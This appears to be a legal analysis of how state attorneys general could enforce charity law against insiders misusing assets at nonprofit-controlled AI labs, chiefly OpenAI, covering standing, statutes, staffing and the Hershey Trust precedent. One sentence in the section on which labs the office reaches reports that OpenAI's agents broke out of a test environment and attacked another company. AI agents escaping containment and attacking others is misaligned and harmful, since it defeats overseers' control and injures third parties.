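# State Attorneys General as Enforcers of Charitable Assets at Nonprofit-Controlled AI Labs

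## Who may sue for a charity, and which AI labs this reaches

State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity law in the United States. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and has long represented the public in disputes over charitable assets, meaning property that the law ties to a charity's stated purpose. Most of this work concerns hospitals, schools, museums and family foundations. It extends to artificial intelligence because OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in California. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California therefore have powers over OpenAI that they lack over most of its competitors.

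Suppose a senior executive at a nonprofit-controlled AI lab owns a trading firm. He tells a dozen of the lab's engineers to work for the firm, gives it an unreleased model, and reserves a tenth of the lab's chips for it for three months. The lab's accounts record the work as internal research, and the board is not told. He is a diverting executive, meaning a lab insider who uses the lab's models, computing power or staff for personal ends. Whether anyone can stop him before the harm occurs depends first on who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court.

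### Why "all of humanity" cannot sue

In a charitable trust, trustees hold property that they must use for a charitable purpose, such as running a school or relieving poverty. A nonprofit corporation pursues the same kind of purpose, but it is a company with a charter, directors and officers, and it owns property in its own name. It has no shareholders, and California forbids nonprofits formed for public purposes to pay out anything resembling a dividend. The leading California authority on both forms is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The majority observed that courts ordinarily apply the rules for charitable trusts to charitable corporations, because in both a small group has sole charge of assets that it must manage for others.

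If a trustee steals from a family trust for two named children, either child can sue. A charity's beneficiaries are an open class, and nobody can say in advance which pupil or patient will gain, so none of them has a claim of their own. In the California Court of Appeal's *Pratt v. Security Trust & Savings Bank* (1936), residents and taxpayers of Los Angeles tried to sue on the public's behalf over a charitable trust in Griffith J. Griffith's will. *Holt* later cited *Pratt* for the rule that such beneficiaries cannot enforce the trust. OpenAI is the extreme case because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. When Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished reviewing the company's new structure in October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review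 of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) named "all of humanity" as the beneficiaries she represents.

Common-law courts long ago settled on having one public official sue on the public's behalf. California codified this rule in section 12598 of its Government Code (2024), which gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting the assets of nonprofits. The rule also protects charities from harassment, since a hospital that any resident could sue would spend much of its money on lawyers.

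The *Holt* court also noted the weaknesses of relying on an attorney general, who may never learn of wrongdoing inside a charity, may not know the charity well enough to understand what the conduct means, and has so many other duties that he tends to sue only where the public harm is serious. In that case, three trustees of an osteopathic college with more than $1.5 million in assets had sued the other 23, who planned to turn it into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had already reviewed the plan and declined to act, concluding that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest". The court called his test clearly incorrect. A charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them, and using them to help the public in some other way is still a breach. An executive who diverted a nonprofit's computing power to another project therefore could not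 defend the decision by showing that the project was worthwhile.

### Who else may sue in California

The college trustees won the right to continue their suit without the attorney general's consent. The majority reasoned that fellow trustees are few, have a duty to manage the charity, and are best placed to discover a breach. Justice McComb wrote in dissent that the legislature had named only the attorney general. He added that a board acts by majority, so a minority director had no more right than anyone else to contest its decisions in court.

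California's legislature later sided with the majority. Its Nonprofit Corporation Law, in force since 1980, lists who may sue for each kind of wrong. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code covers breach of a charitable trust. Section 5233 covers self-dealing, a transaction in which a charity's director has a personal financial interest. Section 5223 covers the removal of directors for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty.

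| Who | Breach of charitable trust (5142) | Self-dealing (5233) | Removing a director (5223) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relator | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| A current director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An officer | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| The nonprofit itself | Yes | Yes | Not on the list |
| Members, where the nonprofit has any | In the nonprofit's name | In the nonprofit's name | Only as a group (20, or fewer in a small membership) |
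| Holder of a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the assets | Yes | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Employees, other donors, the public | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |

The engineers in the example, who would know most about the diversion, are in the bottom row. They could report it to the attorney general but could not sue for the charity themselves.

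Among private parties, directors have the strongest right to sue for a charity, but until recently a hostile board could defeat it. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a San Diego charity. In May 2017 she sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. That November the four re-elected one another, and nobody nominated her. The lower courts then threw out her case because she was no longer a director. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), more than six years after she filed, the Supreme Court of California unanimously reversed on this preliminary point, holding that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing her seat. The court reasoned that any other rule would let directors end a lawsuit by voting out the person who brought it, and would put the whole burden of enforcement on the attorney general.

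*Turner* protects a director who sues before leaving the board, but a director who leaves without having sued loses the right to sue. Directors can leave quickly, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later, and several directors who had opposed him left, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025).

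A relator is a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue in the office's name and under its control. This arrangement suits a plaintiff with knowledge and money, because it spares the office much of the cost. It doesn't protect a plaintiff if the attorney general disagrees with them, because California's regulations let the office withdraw, dismiss or take over a relator's case at any stage. The trustees in *Holt* were not relators.

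Once a donor gives money to a charity, the donor has no say over it unless they reserved one, for instance in a contract or in a clause that returns the money if the charity changes its purpose. "Without a binding legal contract, a donor cannot control a nonprofit's choice" to become a for-profit, Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025). Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI is the best-known attempt to get around this limit. In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) refused to end the case before trial, and the judge held that Musk had not lost his standing by giving $38 million through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. But she had already dismissed the claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf.

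The last group that may sue is people with a "special interest". *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), a California Court of Appeal case about art museums, limited standing beyond the attorney general to parties with a "special and definite interest" in the trust, such as a trustee. A later decision narrowed the category further. A regional Narcotics Anonymous group lost its suit against the body that holds the fellowship's publishing rights in trust because the special-interest exception covers only irrevocable charitable trusts, according to a note on the case by the law firm Severson & Werson. ChatGPT users and safety campaigners have a general stake in how OpenAI behaves, but a court seems unlikely to treat that as a definite interest in the Foundation's property. Outsiders therefore mostly write to the attorney general, as more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups did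 about OpenAI in April 2025.

### Delaware's rule

The California sections above are part of the state's law for nonprofits formed there, but the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation. By long-standing convention, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties to their corporation. The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 follows that convention, describing the Foundation directors' duties of loyalty and care as duties under Delaware law. The boundary is not entirely clear, since OpenAI (2026), in a brief against Musk, relied on California's section 5223 to argue that a former donor and former director cannot seek the removal of a director. Still, anyone who wants to sue over the Foundation's internal affairs has to take Delaware law into account.

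Delaware has no counterpart to section 5142. Its rule comes mainly from judges, and Jennings's office summarised it in October 2025 by saying that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which concerned a family foundation's dealings in stock, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. It also judged them by corporate law rather than the stricter law of trusts. A trustee who deals with himself is generally in breach even if the price was good, whereas a corporate director can defend such a deal by showing that disinterested colleagues approved it or that its terms were fair. An executive who sat on the board and diverted the charity's assets could make that argument in Delaware, but it would be of little use to him if he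 had hidden the deal.

Fellow directors are also in a weaker position in Delaware than in California. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director of an ordinary company sue on the company's behalf, partly because shareholders could already do so. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so that reasoning does not fully apply, and a Delaware judge might one day accept the argument that prevailed in *Holt*. Until then, a lone dissenting director at a Delaware nonprofit would do better to take the evidence to the attorney general than to rely on having standing.

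### What the office can do, in order

California's main statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 and following). It applies to charitable corporations formed in California and to any "similar foreign corporation doing business or holding property in this State" (2009 text), where "foreign" includes corporations from other American states. The California memorandum names OpenAI's nonprofit as one of these corporations, so OpenAI has acknowledged in writing that the Act applies to it.

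The office normally learns about a charity from its filings. Under the Act, charities must register and report each year on their assets and how they manage them, and larger ones must have audited accounts. These reports arrive months after the year ends and give totals, so they would not show, for example, who had the use of a block of chips in March.

**Demand for documents.** An inquiry usually starts with a letter. On 6 December 2024, a deputy attorney general in California wrote to OpenAI about its plan to become a for-profit. He cited clauses in OpenAI's articles that irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose, and asked for the value of those assets and an account of any transfers by 8 January (KPBS, *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company*, 2025).

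If a letter is not enough, section 12588 of the California Government Code lets the attorney general order people to testify under oath and produce records. The power covers a charity's agents and trustees and any "other person", which is broad enough to include employees of a for-profit subsidiary or the executive's own trading firm. Section 12589 gives the order the force of a subpoena. It requires the office to send the order at least 14 days before the date of attendance and lets the recipient ask a judge to change or postpone it. Delaware's attorney general has a general power to subpoena witnesses and evidence.

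**Notice of asset transfers.** Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code requires a California nonprofit to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. The California Attorney General's guide for nonprofits describes this as a duty of California corporations. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and it has separately promised both states advance notice of certain changes. Neither duty would expose an executive who diverts assets, because he is not selling the lab and would be unlikely to report himself.

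The attorney general can sue under the Act, under the nonprofit and trust statutes, and under the state's general law against unfair business practices, all of which section 12598 lists as tools of charity enforcement. The office has ten years from the wrong to bring most such cases. But under the California Attorney General's regulations, once a charity files written notice of a self-dealing transaction, any suit over it must be brought within two years. A judge can order the charity and the individual defendants to pay the state's legal and expert costs. No court may modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party, so private plaintiffs cannot settle a charity's future without the attorney general.

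An interim order is the attorney general's most important power against a diversion in progress. The attorney general can issue a cease and desist order without going to court under section 12591.1 of the California Government Code, but that order is for breaches of the Act itself, such as refusing to produce records or filing false reports. To halt the diversion, the attorney general would more likely go to court. The same section allows a judge to grant a temporary injunction and any other relief that will "ensure the due application of charitable funds". Under California's ordinary rules of procedure, a judge can also issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side if irreparable harm would otherwise occur before a hearing. The judge must then hold a hearing within about two to three weeks.

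Outside contracts complicate this. Section 5142 does not allow a court to block the performance of a contract unless every party to it is in the case, and it protects a party that has paid in good faith without knowing of the charity's restrictions. In *Holt*, the trustees had to add the California Osteopathic Association as a defendant because the order they wanted would have stopped the college from performing its agreement with the association. If the executive had signed a licence between the lab and his trading firm, the state would have to sue the firm as well to block it. The state could have more trouble undoing an innocent customer's contract with that firm.

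**Removal of directors.** In California, the attorney general can ask a court under section 5223 to remove a director and bar the person from re-election for a period the court sets. Delaware's equivalent, section 225(c) of its General Corporation Law, is much stricter. It requires a felony conviction or an earlier judgment that the director breached the duty of loyalty, which is the duty to put the organisation's interests before personal gain, and only the corporation or one of its stockholders or members can apply. Neither section covers an executive who is not on the board. The board is responsible for dismissing such an executive, so an attorney general can seek a dismissal only by pressing the directors.

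Courts can order restitution, damages and an accounting, which is a court-supervised reckoning of what someone took and earned. For self-dealing, section 5233 also lets a court charge a director for the value of the use of the charity's property, which suits a case of borrowed chips. The fixed penalties are much smaller. Section 12591.1 caps the penalty for violating the Act with intent to defraud at $10,000. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1,000 each, plus $100 for every day they continue after notice.

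A judge can appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of the charity's property and runs its affairs for the court. This remedy is workable at a museum or a small foundation. But a receiver for an AI lab's parent would need people who understand the lab's systems, and most of them work for the lab.

**Dissolution.** Under section 284 of the General Corporation Law, Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. California's attorney general can seek to dissolve nonprofits formed in California. For a Delaware charity, the nearest equivalent is to suspend or revoke the registration it needs to operate and raise money in California. No attorney general would use either remedy against a charity whose directors were victims of an executive who diverted its assets, since it would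 hurt the charity more than the executive.

### Which labs fall under the office

An attorney general's power to protect charitable assets reaches OpenAI in both states, but less directly than if money were missing from a charity's own bank account. The Foundation's charitable assets include its shares in OpenAI Group and the rights that come with them, above all the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The models, the chips and most of the staff sit in OpenAI Group and its subsidiaries. An executive who diverted property there would be taking it from a company that the charity controls and partly owns, and the charity would lose through a fall in the value of its shares and harm to its mission. An attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors have a duty to use their control to stop him, and could sue them if they did not. California has so far taken a different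 route. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A public nuisance claim is available against any business, whether or not a charity controls it.

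Anthropic is the harder case because its structure looks partly like a charity. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to a September 2023 Anthropic post, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company holds a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing part of the board, eventually a majority. The post described the Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law, meaning a trust that serves an aim and has no named people as beneficiaries.

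A purpose trust need not be charitable, and Anthropic did not present this one as a charity. The law generally requires a charitable trust to serve only charitable ends, but these trustees are to see that the company balances its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The enforcement terms also suggest that the Trust is not a charity. John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and the corporate lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman wrote in October 2023 that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Large enough majorities of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. An attorney general could still argue that a trust for the long-term benefit of humanity is charitable in substance, and if a court agreed, the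 Delaware rule and California's Act would both become relevant. No court appears to have ruled on the point, and the argument looks weak on the published descriptions.

That leaves the public purpose in the company's own charter, which Delaware law gives the public almost no way to enforce. Under section 365 of the General Corporation Law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated public benefit, but they owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares may sue over this balancing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 percent. At OpenAI's March 2025 funding-round valuation of $300 billion, 2 percent is $6 billion. The statute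 gives the attorney general no role in these suits.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, but its largest holder of governance rights is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received roughly a quarter of the shares in 2025, well above the 2 percent needed to sue over the company's purpose, so it can bring such a suit itself, and an attorney general can ask why it has not. At Anthropic, private investors decide whether to sue. An executive who diverted company assets at Anthropic, Google or Meta would answer to the board, to stockholders suing on the company's behalf and, if the diversion was a crime, to prosecutors.

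## How many people supervise charities, and with what money

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can demand OpenAI's records and take its nonprofit to court, but their staff must first notice a problem and then pursue it. In most states, few people supervise charities, and many of them have other duties.

### The national count

The main survey of these offices is *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), produced by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School. It covered attorneys general's offices in the states, the District of Columbia and several territories, along with any other agency that shares the work, usually the secretary of state. About nine in ten of the 61 offices replied, and the researchers interviewed officials at 39. They gathered the answers in 2013 and 2014 and promised confidentiality, so the results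 do not show how many people worked on charities in California or Delaware.

The researchers counted about 355 full-time-equivalent staff in 48 jurisdictions, including accountants, investigators and support staff as well as lawyers. Fifteen of the 48 jurisdictions, or 31 percent, had less than one full-time employee for charities, which can mean a consumer-protection lawyer who handles a charity file when one comes in. Ten more had fewer than three, and only nine had ten or more. Among attorneys general's offices alone, the share with less than one full-time employee was higher, at 16 of 41. Lott and colleagues put the number of charities at about a million, or roughly 2,800 for each employee.

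These figures are now more than a decade old, and nobody appears to have repeated the count. The Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* lists follow-up work as late as 2026, including a database of state charity statutes, an index of how widely each state regulates, and a 2025 brief on how often nonprofits hear from their regulators, but no second staff census. Staffing had changed little before the survey: 53 percent of offices reported the same number of people as in 2008, 31 percent reported more and 13 percent fewer. The researchers also asked about money but judged the answers "neither useful nor valid", so there is no national spending figure.

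### California

California's Charitable Trusts Section has two parts. The Registry of Charities and Fundraisers, in Sacramento, handles registrations and annual reports. The Legal and Audit Unit, in Los Angeles and San Francisco, investigates charities and sues them.

The latest staff figure for the registry is from July 2017, when Elizabeth Kim, a supervising deputy attorney general, said it had a registrar and more than 50 staff, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Updates from the California Attorney General on Charity Regulation and Enforcement*. There seems to be no comparable public figure for the lawyers and auditors, who would handle a case like the diverting executive's. The California state budget's *Department of Justice* chapter for 2025–26 lists positions by division, and its 2,184 Legal Services posts include the charity lawyers along with those who handle criminal appeals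 and defend state agencies in court.

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers*, a slide presentation for the state Senate, 109,287 charities were on the register. Over the two years 2022–24, the registry processed 139,071 annual renewals and 12,989 new registrations, and sent 78,175 delinquency notices to charities that were behind on their filings.

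| | Staff | Charities | Charities per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 jurisdictions, 2013–14 | About 355 | About 1 million | About 2,800 |
| California's registry (staff in 2017, charities in about 2024) | More than 50 | 109,287 | At most about 2,200 |
| California's charity lawyers and auditors | Not public | 109,287 | Unknown |
| Delaware's charity staff | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

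If the registry still has about 50 people, each handles about 1,400 renewals a year, or five to six every working day, along with new registrations, complaints, raffles and dissolutions. That leaves little time to study any one report.

The filings are also incomplete. If all 109,287 charities had renewed every year, the registry would have processed almost 219,000 renewals in two years, but it processed about 64 percent of that number. Some charities did not file, and some filings were probably still waiting for review. In 2017 Kim said that 62,000 organisations were delinquent and another 137,000 had not registered. Thousands of nonprofits received delinquency notices in late 2025 and had until 15 January 2026 to catch up, according to *An Opportunity to Get Current in the Registry of Charities and Fundraisers*, a notice from CalNonprofits, the state's association of nonprofits. Online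 donation platforms have had to register since 2024, and nearly a fifth were not in compliance, according to Oakland Voices' *Nearly one in five donation platforms not in compliance with California law*, which quotes a nonprofit leader who called the registry "a disaster".

Charities complain that the registry penalises them for paperwork errors. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2221* (2026), an analysis of a bill to change the system, describes charities that lost access to fundraising platforms over minor clerical mistakes. The bill would give a delinquent charity three 60-day periods to correct its filings and would require a formal administrative process before any suspension or cease and desist order. Those protections make sense for a small food bank with a missing form, but they would also add steps for the attorney general's office when a charity withholds records on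 purpose.

Better staffing at the registry would do little to expose the executive who diverts engineers' work and chips. The annual renewal form has nine questions, including whether the charity lost money to embezzlement that year and whether it made loans to its directors or contracts with them. The person signing for the nonprofit answers under penalty of perjury, but can answer no in good faith if the executive has recorded the work and the chips as internal research.

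Under section 12587.1 of the California Government Code, registration, renewal and late fees go into a dedicated fund that pays for running the registry. The smallest charities pay $25 a year and larger ones pay more. The state budget gives the fund $10.5 million for 2025–26, up from $8.2 million two years earlier. That is about $96 for each registered charity and 0.8 percent of the Department of Justice's $1.32 billion budget. The budget does not list the charity lawyers' salaries separately, so $10.5 million understates what the state spends on charity supervision as a whole.

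The same budget includes $51.3 million for an Unfair Competition Law Fund, almost five times as much. California brought its November 2026 suit against OpenAI partly under the unfair competition law. If the fund can pay for such a case, choosing consumer law over charity law also gave the state access to more money.

### Delaware

The Delaware Department of Justice reports 220 attorneys and more than 200 other staff. In Delaware Lawyer (2022), a former attorney general put the total at 515 employees, 242 of them attorneys, up from 133 positions in 1983. These figures cover the whole department, which prosecutes crimes and handles family cases as well as consumer fraud.

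No public figure separates the Delaware Department of Justice's charity work from its other work. The department's *About The Office* names directors for the Family Division, the Fraud and Consumer Protection Division and the Office of Civil Rights and Public Trust, but none for charities. Lawyers in one of these units most likely handle charity matters alongside their other cases. Lott and colleagues found that 14 jurisdictions elsewhere placed charity work inside consumer protection, while 13 had a separate charities bureau in the attorney general's office. Delaware's lawyers may know a good deal about corporate disputes, but the public cannot check how many people the state has to oversee the OpenAI Foundation.

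### How a small office buys capacity

An office with three charity lawyers can still run a large case because it can get most of the help it needs from others. The quickest source is the rest of the attorney general's staff. Lott and colleagues found that even offices with a charities bureau draw on colleagues in consumer protection, antitrust, bankruptcy, criminal law and appeals. States also share cases. In March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and ten states, including California, jointly sued the Cancer Recovery Foundation for deceiving donors, according to the *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024) from NASCO, the association of state charity officials. Delaware and California could divide the work on OpenAI in the same way, though each would still need people who could understand the evidence.

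An attorney general's office can hire private law firms, accountants or appraisers for specialist questions. California's Department of Justice sometimes seeks an independent appraisal when it reviews a charity's transaction, according to *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to advise it on OpenAI's restructuring. Bankers can estimate the value of a block of shares, but to find out who had used a tenth of a lab's chips, and for what, a state would need engineers who can read a computing cluster's logs.

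The state can then seek repayment of these costs from the defendants under section 12598 of the California Government Code. That takes a court order, so the office must pay up front and may wait years to get the money back. The charity, whose assets the office is trying to protect, also pays part of the costs. An agreement can avoid the wait, and California obtained a right to repayment of its review costs from OpenAI without a trial.

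A cheaper method is to make the charity investigate itself. Minnesota's attorney general alleged that the founder of Gateway STEM Academy, a charter school, had directed $300,000 to companies that he and three of the school's directors or officers owned or controlled. In a December 2023 settlement, a reconstituted board agreed to find out how the payments had happened and not to work with those people again. The OpenAI Foundation could pay for a far more thorough inquiry than either state could. But the method depends on directors who are independent of the suspect, and the Minnesota board had to change first.

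OpenAI does not appear to publish its legal spending, so it can't be compared directly with California's. The company's $300 billion valuation in March 2025 was almost 230 times the 2025–26 budget of the entire California Department of Justice. A valuation is not cash, but a company of that size can afford to contest every subpoena, while a state has to take staff from other cases to respond.

Some Californians have proposed a permanent regulator instead. In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office reviewed a ballot initiative that would create a seven-member board to oversee nonprofits engaged in research or technology that change their legal form or transfer significant assets. The board would also oversee the companies that receive those assets. It could charge up to $250,000 a year to certify an organisation's compliance, plus a fee based on the organisation's assets. The office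 expected the measure to cost between millions and tens of millions of dollars a year, possibly the low hundreds of millions, mostly covered by fees and penalties. Even the middle of that range is more than the registry receives for supervising 109,287 charities. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many organisations the measure would cover, but it gives some idea of what close supervision of technology charities would cost.

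### Whether thin staffing leaves misconduct unpoliced

Lott and colleagues called staff resources "minuscule compared with the oversight they are expected to provide" and described a system that relies heavily on the public and trust. Some experts doubt that better funding would be enough. Marcus Owens, a lawyer who had worked in the federal tax agency's division for exempt organisations, argued in *Charity Oversight* (Owens 2013) for combining self-regulation with government oversight. The American securities industry uses this model, with member-run bodies policing brokers under a federal agency.

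The way cases begin supports the critics. Kim said California's cases came from public complaints, the press, annual filings and notices from probate courts, which handle wills. In Washington, DC, the attorney general began investigating a police lodge's liquor sales after The Washington Post reported on them. An office that works this way will miss a well-hidden diversion of assets until an insider speaks up. Still, nobody has measured how much charity misconduct goes unpunished. Lott and colleagues did not count how often offices bring cases. The ratio of 2,800 charities per employee is only a rough guide, since many charities are tiny and need almost no attention.

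NASCO's sample, which covers September 2023 to September 2024, only partly supports the argument by defenders of the present system that a small office can do its job by concentrating on the few largest cases. Minnesota pursued a charity president over $19,501.63, and Kansas won $50,922.36 from a horse-rescue charity and its president. The Kansas president violated a temporary restraining order and the court held the president in contempt, so even a small case can bring a quick court order, though the defendant may not obey it. California's cases were larger. Two founders returned $1.7 million of the $2.4 million that their charity had paid them, and a raffle promoter agreed to pay $5.5 million. NASCO says the report is not comprehensive, and states may choose cases that make good warnings, but the selection does not suggest that offices reserve their effort for the largest charities.

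The defenders' better argument is that at least 85 percent of the offices in the survey used informal resolutions or settlements, many of which never became public. Lott and colleagues therefore concluded that state activity was "more robust" than people in the charitable sector assumed. Two of the researchers had worked for the attorneys general of New York and California, so they had inside knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for the offices. In the survey, small offices were about as likely as large ones to use most enforcement tools, although large offices more often sought criminal penalties or repayment to the charity.

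The Urban Institute's 2018 brief *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* reanalysed the same data and found that staffing was related to the scope of enforcement and outreach. The two findings are compatible, because an office that has sought one injunction in five years and an office that seeks ten a year can both report that they use injunctions. The brief acknowledges that its data did not cover the strength or amount of enforcement.

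For OpenAI, the shortage of staff matters more before a complaint than after one. Both attorneys general have already assigned people to oversee the company, and either office could borrow more once it had evidence that charitable assets were being diverted. Lott and colleagues counted lawyers, accountants, investigators and support workers, few of whom could be expected to recognise misuse of a computing cluster from its records. California's 2025–26 budget proposed one and a half new positions for the state's AI Transparency Act and one for its law on disclosing training data, but neither law concerns charitable assets.

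## Stopping a sale and enforcing its terms: the Hershey Trust and Mission Hospital

A state can step in before a charity sells a major asset, or it can allow the sale on conditions and try to enforce them later. Pennsylvania stepped in in 2002, when the trust behind a boarding school set out to sell Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker. The state's attorney general obtained an interim order, which holds matters in place until trial, 23 days after he first went to court. In 2019, North Carolina allowed a nonprofit to sell Mission Hospital in Asheville, on conditions, to HCA, a for-profit hospital chain. Its attorney general sued over the hospital in December 2023, and the case has still not reached trial.

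### Hershey, 2002

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine set up a charitable trust in 1909 to run a school for orphans in central Pennsylvania. In 1918 he gave it most of his fortune, including control of his chocolate company. *Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant* (Zehr, 2002) put the trust's assets at $5.5 billion. About 58 percent of those assets were Hershey shares, and the trust controlled 77 percent of the company's votes, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. The trustee was the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also managed the school. In 2002 they proposed to sell the whole stake and spread the money across other investments.

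Attorney General Michael Fisher objected that a buyer would cut jobs and close plants in and around the town of Hershey. He went to the Orphans' Court, the branch of Pennsylvania's trial courts that supervises trusts. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002), President Judge Colins's ruling on appeal, reprints the findings of Orphans' Court judge Warren Morgan and is the source for nearly all the dates below.

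| Date in 2002 | Event | Days since the news |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The Wall Street Journal reports the plan to sell | 0 |
| 12 August | Fisher asks the court to make any sale conditional on its approval | 18 |
| 19 August | Morgan orders the trustees to explain why they should not disclose the sale process and face a hearing | 25 |
| 23 August | Fisher asks for an injunction without a hearing; Morgan waits to hear both sides | 29 |
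| 3 September | Hearing | 40 |
| 4 September | Morgan forbids the trustees to commit to a sale | 41 |
| 10 September | Morgan gives his reasons | 47 |
| 18 September | The Commonwealth Court upholds the order and gives Morgan 30 days to decide the dispute itself | 55 |

The trustees dropped the sale that same month, which left the underlying dispute undecided.

In Pennsylvania, a judge may grant a preliminary injunction only if five conditions are met. The order must prevent immediate and irreparable harm that money could not adequately compensate. Refusing the order must do more harm than granting it. The order must restore the situation that existed before the dispute. It must be a suitable way to stop a manifest wrong. The applicant must also have a clear right to relief, which normally means being likely to win at trial.

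Morgan relied on testimony from Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey Foods, to find a risk of irreparable harm. Zimmerman said a buyer would probably reduce the workforce and would soon consider moving or closing plants. Fisher could not prove that any of this would happen, but Morgan held that Fisher did not have to, because nobody could reverse a completed sale. Final bids were two or three weeks away, and a contract was likely to follow within a day or two. The trustees argued that delay would cost the school money. Morgan found an independent witness, who thought bidders would wait, more persuasive than the trustees' investment banker. His narrow order let the company keep collecting bids but barred the trustees from committing to one.

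The clear right to relief was the hardest condition for Fisher to meet, and Morgan made it easier. He held that an applicant who had satisfied the other conditions needed only to raise "substantial legal questions" for a full hearing to settle, and he identified two. The first was whether Hershey had meant the trust to keep the company, since he had kept it until his death in 1945 and had built the town, the school and the trust company around it. The second was whether the trustees had abused their discretion, because the school already had more income than it needed and they had not explained why they should give up control instead of selling only some of the shares. The trustees cited a duty to diversify, but Pennsylvania had imposed no such duty until 1999, and the statute that created it exempted existing trusts.

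On appeal, Colins asked only whether Morgan had "apparently reasonable grounds" for the order, and left open whether an attorney general may block an otherwise lawful sale to protect a town. Judge Pellegrini, dissenting, thought the court had to answer that question. In his view, an attorney general may enforce a trust's terms for the people it serves, here the pupils, but may not act as a co-trustee on behalf of the public. He would have made Fisher wait until there was an agreement to challenge. He also read the order as broader than Morgan had described it, because it barred any "understanding" that could commit the trustees and so ruled out serious negotiation.

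Pellegrini's point resembles the rule in *Holt* that a wider public benefit does not excuse a departure from a charity's own purpose. The trust existed to educate children, and its stated purpose did not include preserving factory jobs. Morgan answered that Hershey had been "concerned for children and for his community" and had set up other trusts for the township. That may be a fair reading of an unusual founder, but it gives little support to attorneys general who want to weigh local jobs in other cases.

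Fisher could act within weeks partly because the trustees' plan was public, so he did not have to investigate to learn of it. The court had to forbid only one act, committing to a sale, and only the trustees could perform it. A court was also already supervising the trust. Fisher filed under the docket number of a 1963 case in which the trustees had sought permission to build a hospital, and Morgan could draw on the trust's earlier filings. In 1999 its officers had sworn that the trust had more than enough accumulated income to run the school forever, which weakened their new claim that they needed to diversify. An attorney general pursuing an executive who hides what he takes would start with none of these advantages.

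### What the intervention cost

Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, tried to measure the cost of stopping the sale from Hershey's share price. They used an event study, a standard method in finance that estimates how a share would normally have moved over a given period, usually from its past relationship to the wider market, and subtracts that from how it did move. The difference, called the abnormal return, is the part that investors attribute to the news.

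Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 when the plan became public, and fell to $65.00 after the trustees gave up. Klick and Sitkoff calculated an abnormal return of more than 25 percent on the announcement and a loss of nearly 12 percent on the cancellation. A 12 percent fall to $65.00 implies an earlier price of about $74, so the shares had apparently already fallen once the state went to court. Klick and Sitkoff also compared Hershey with its competitors, considered whether news of the sale had leaked early, and discussed how hard it is to draw conclusions from a single firm.

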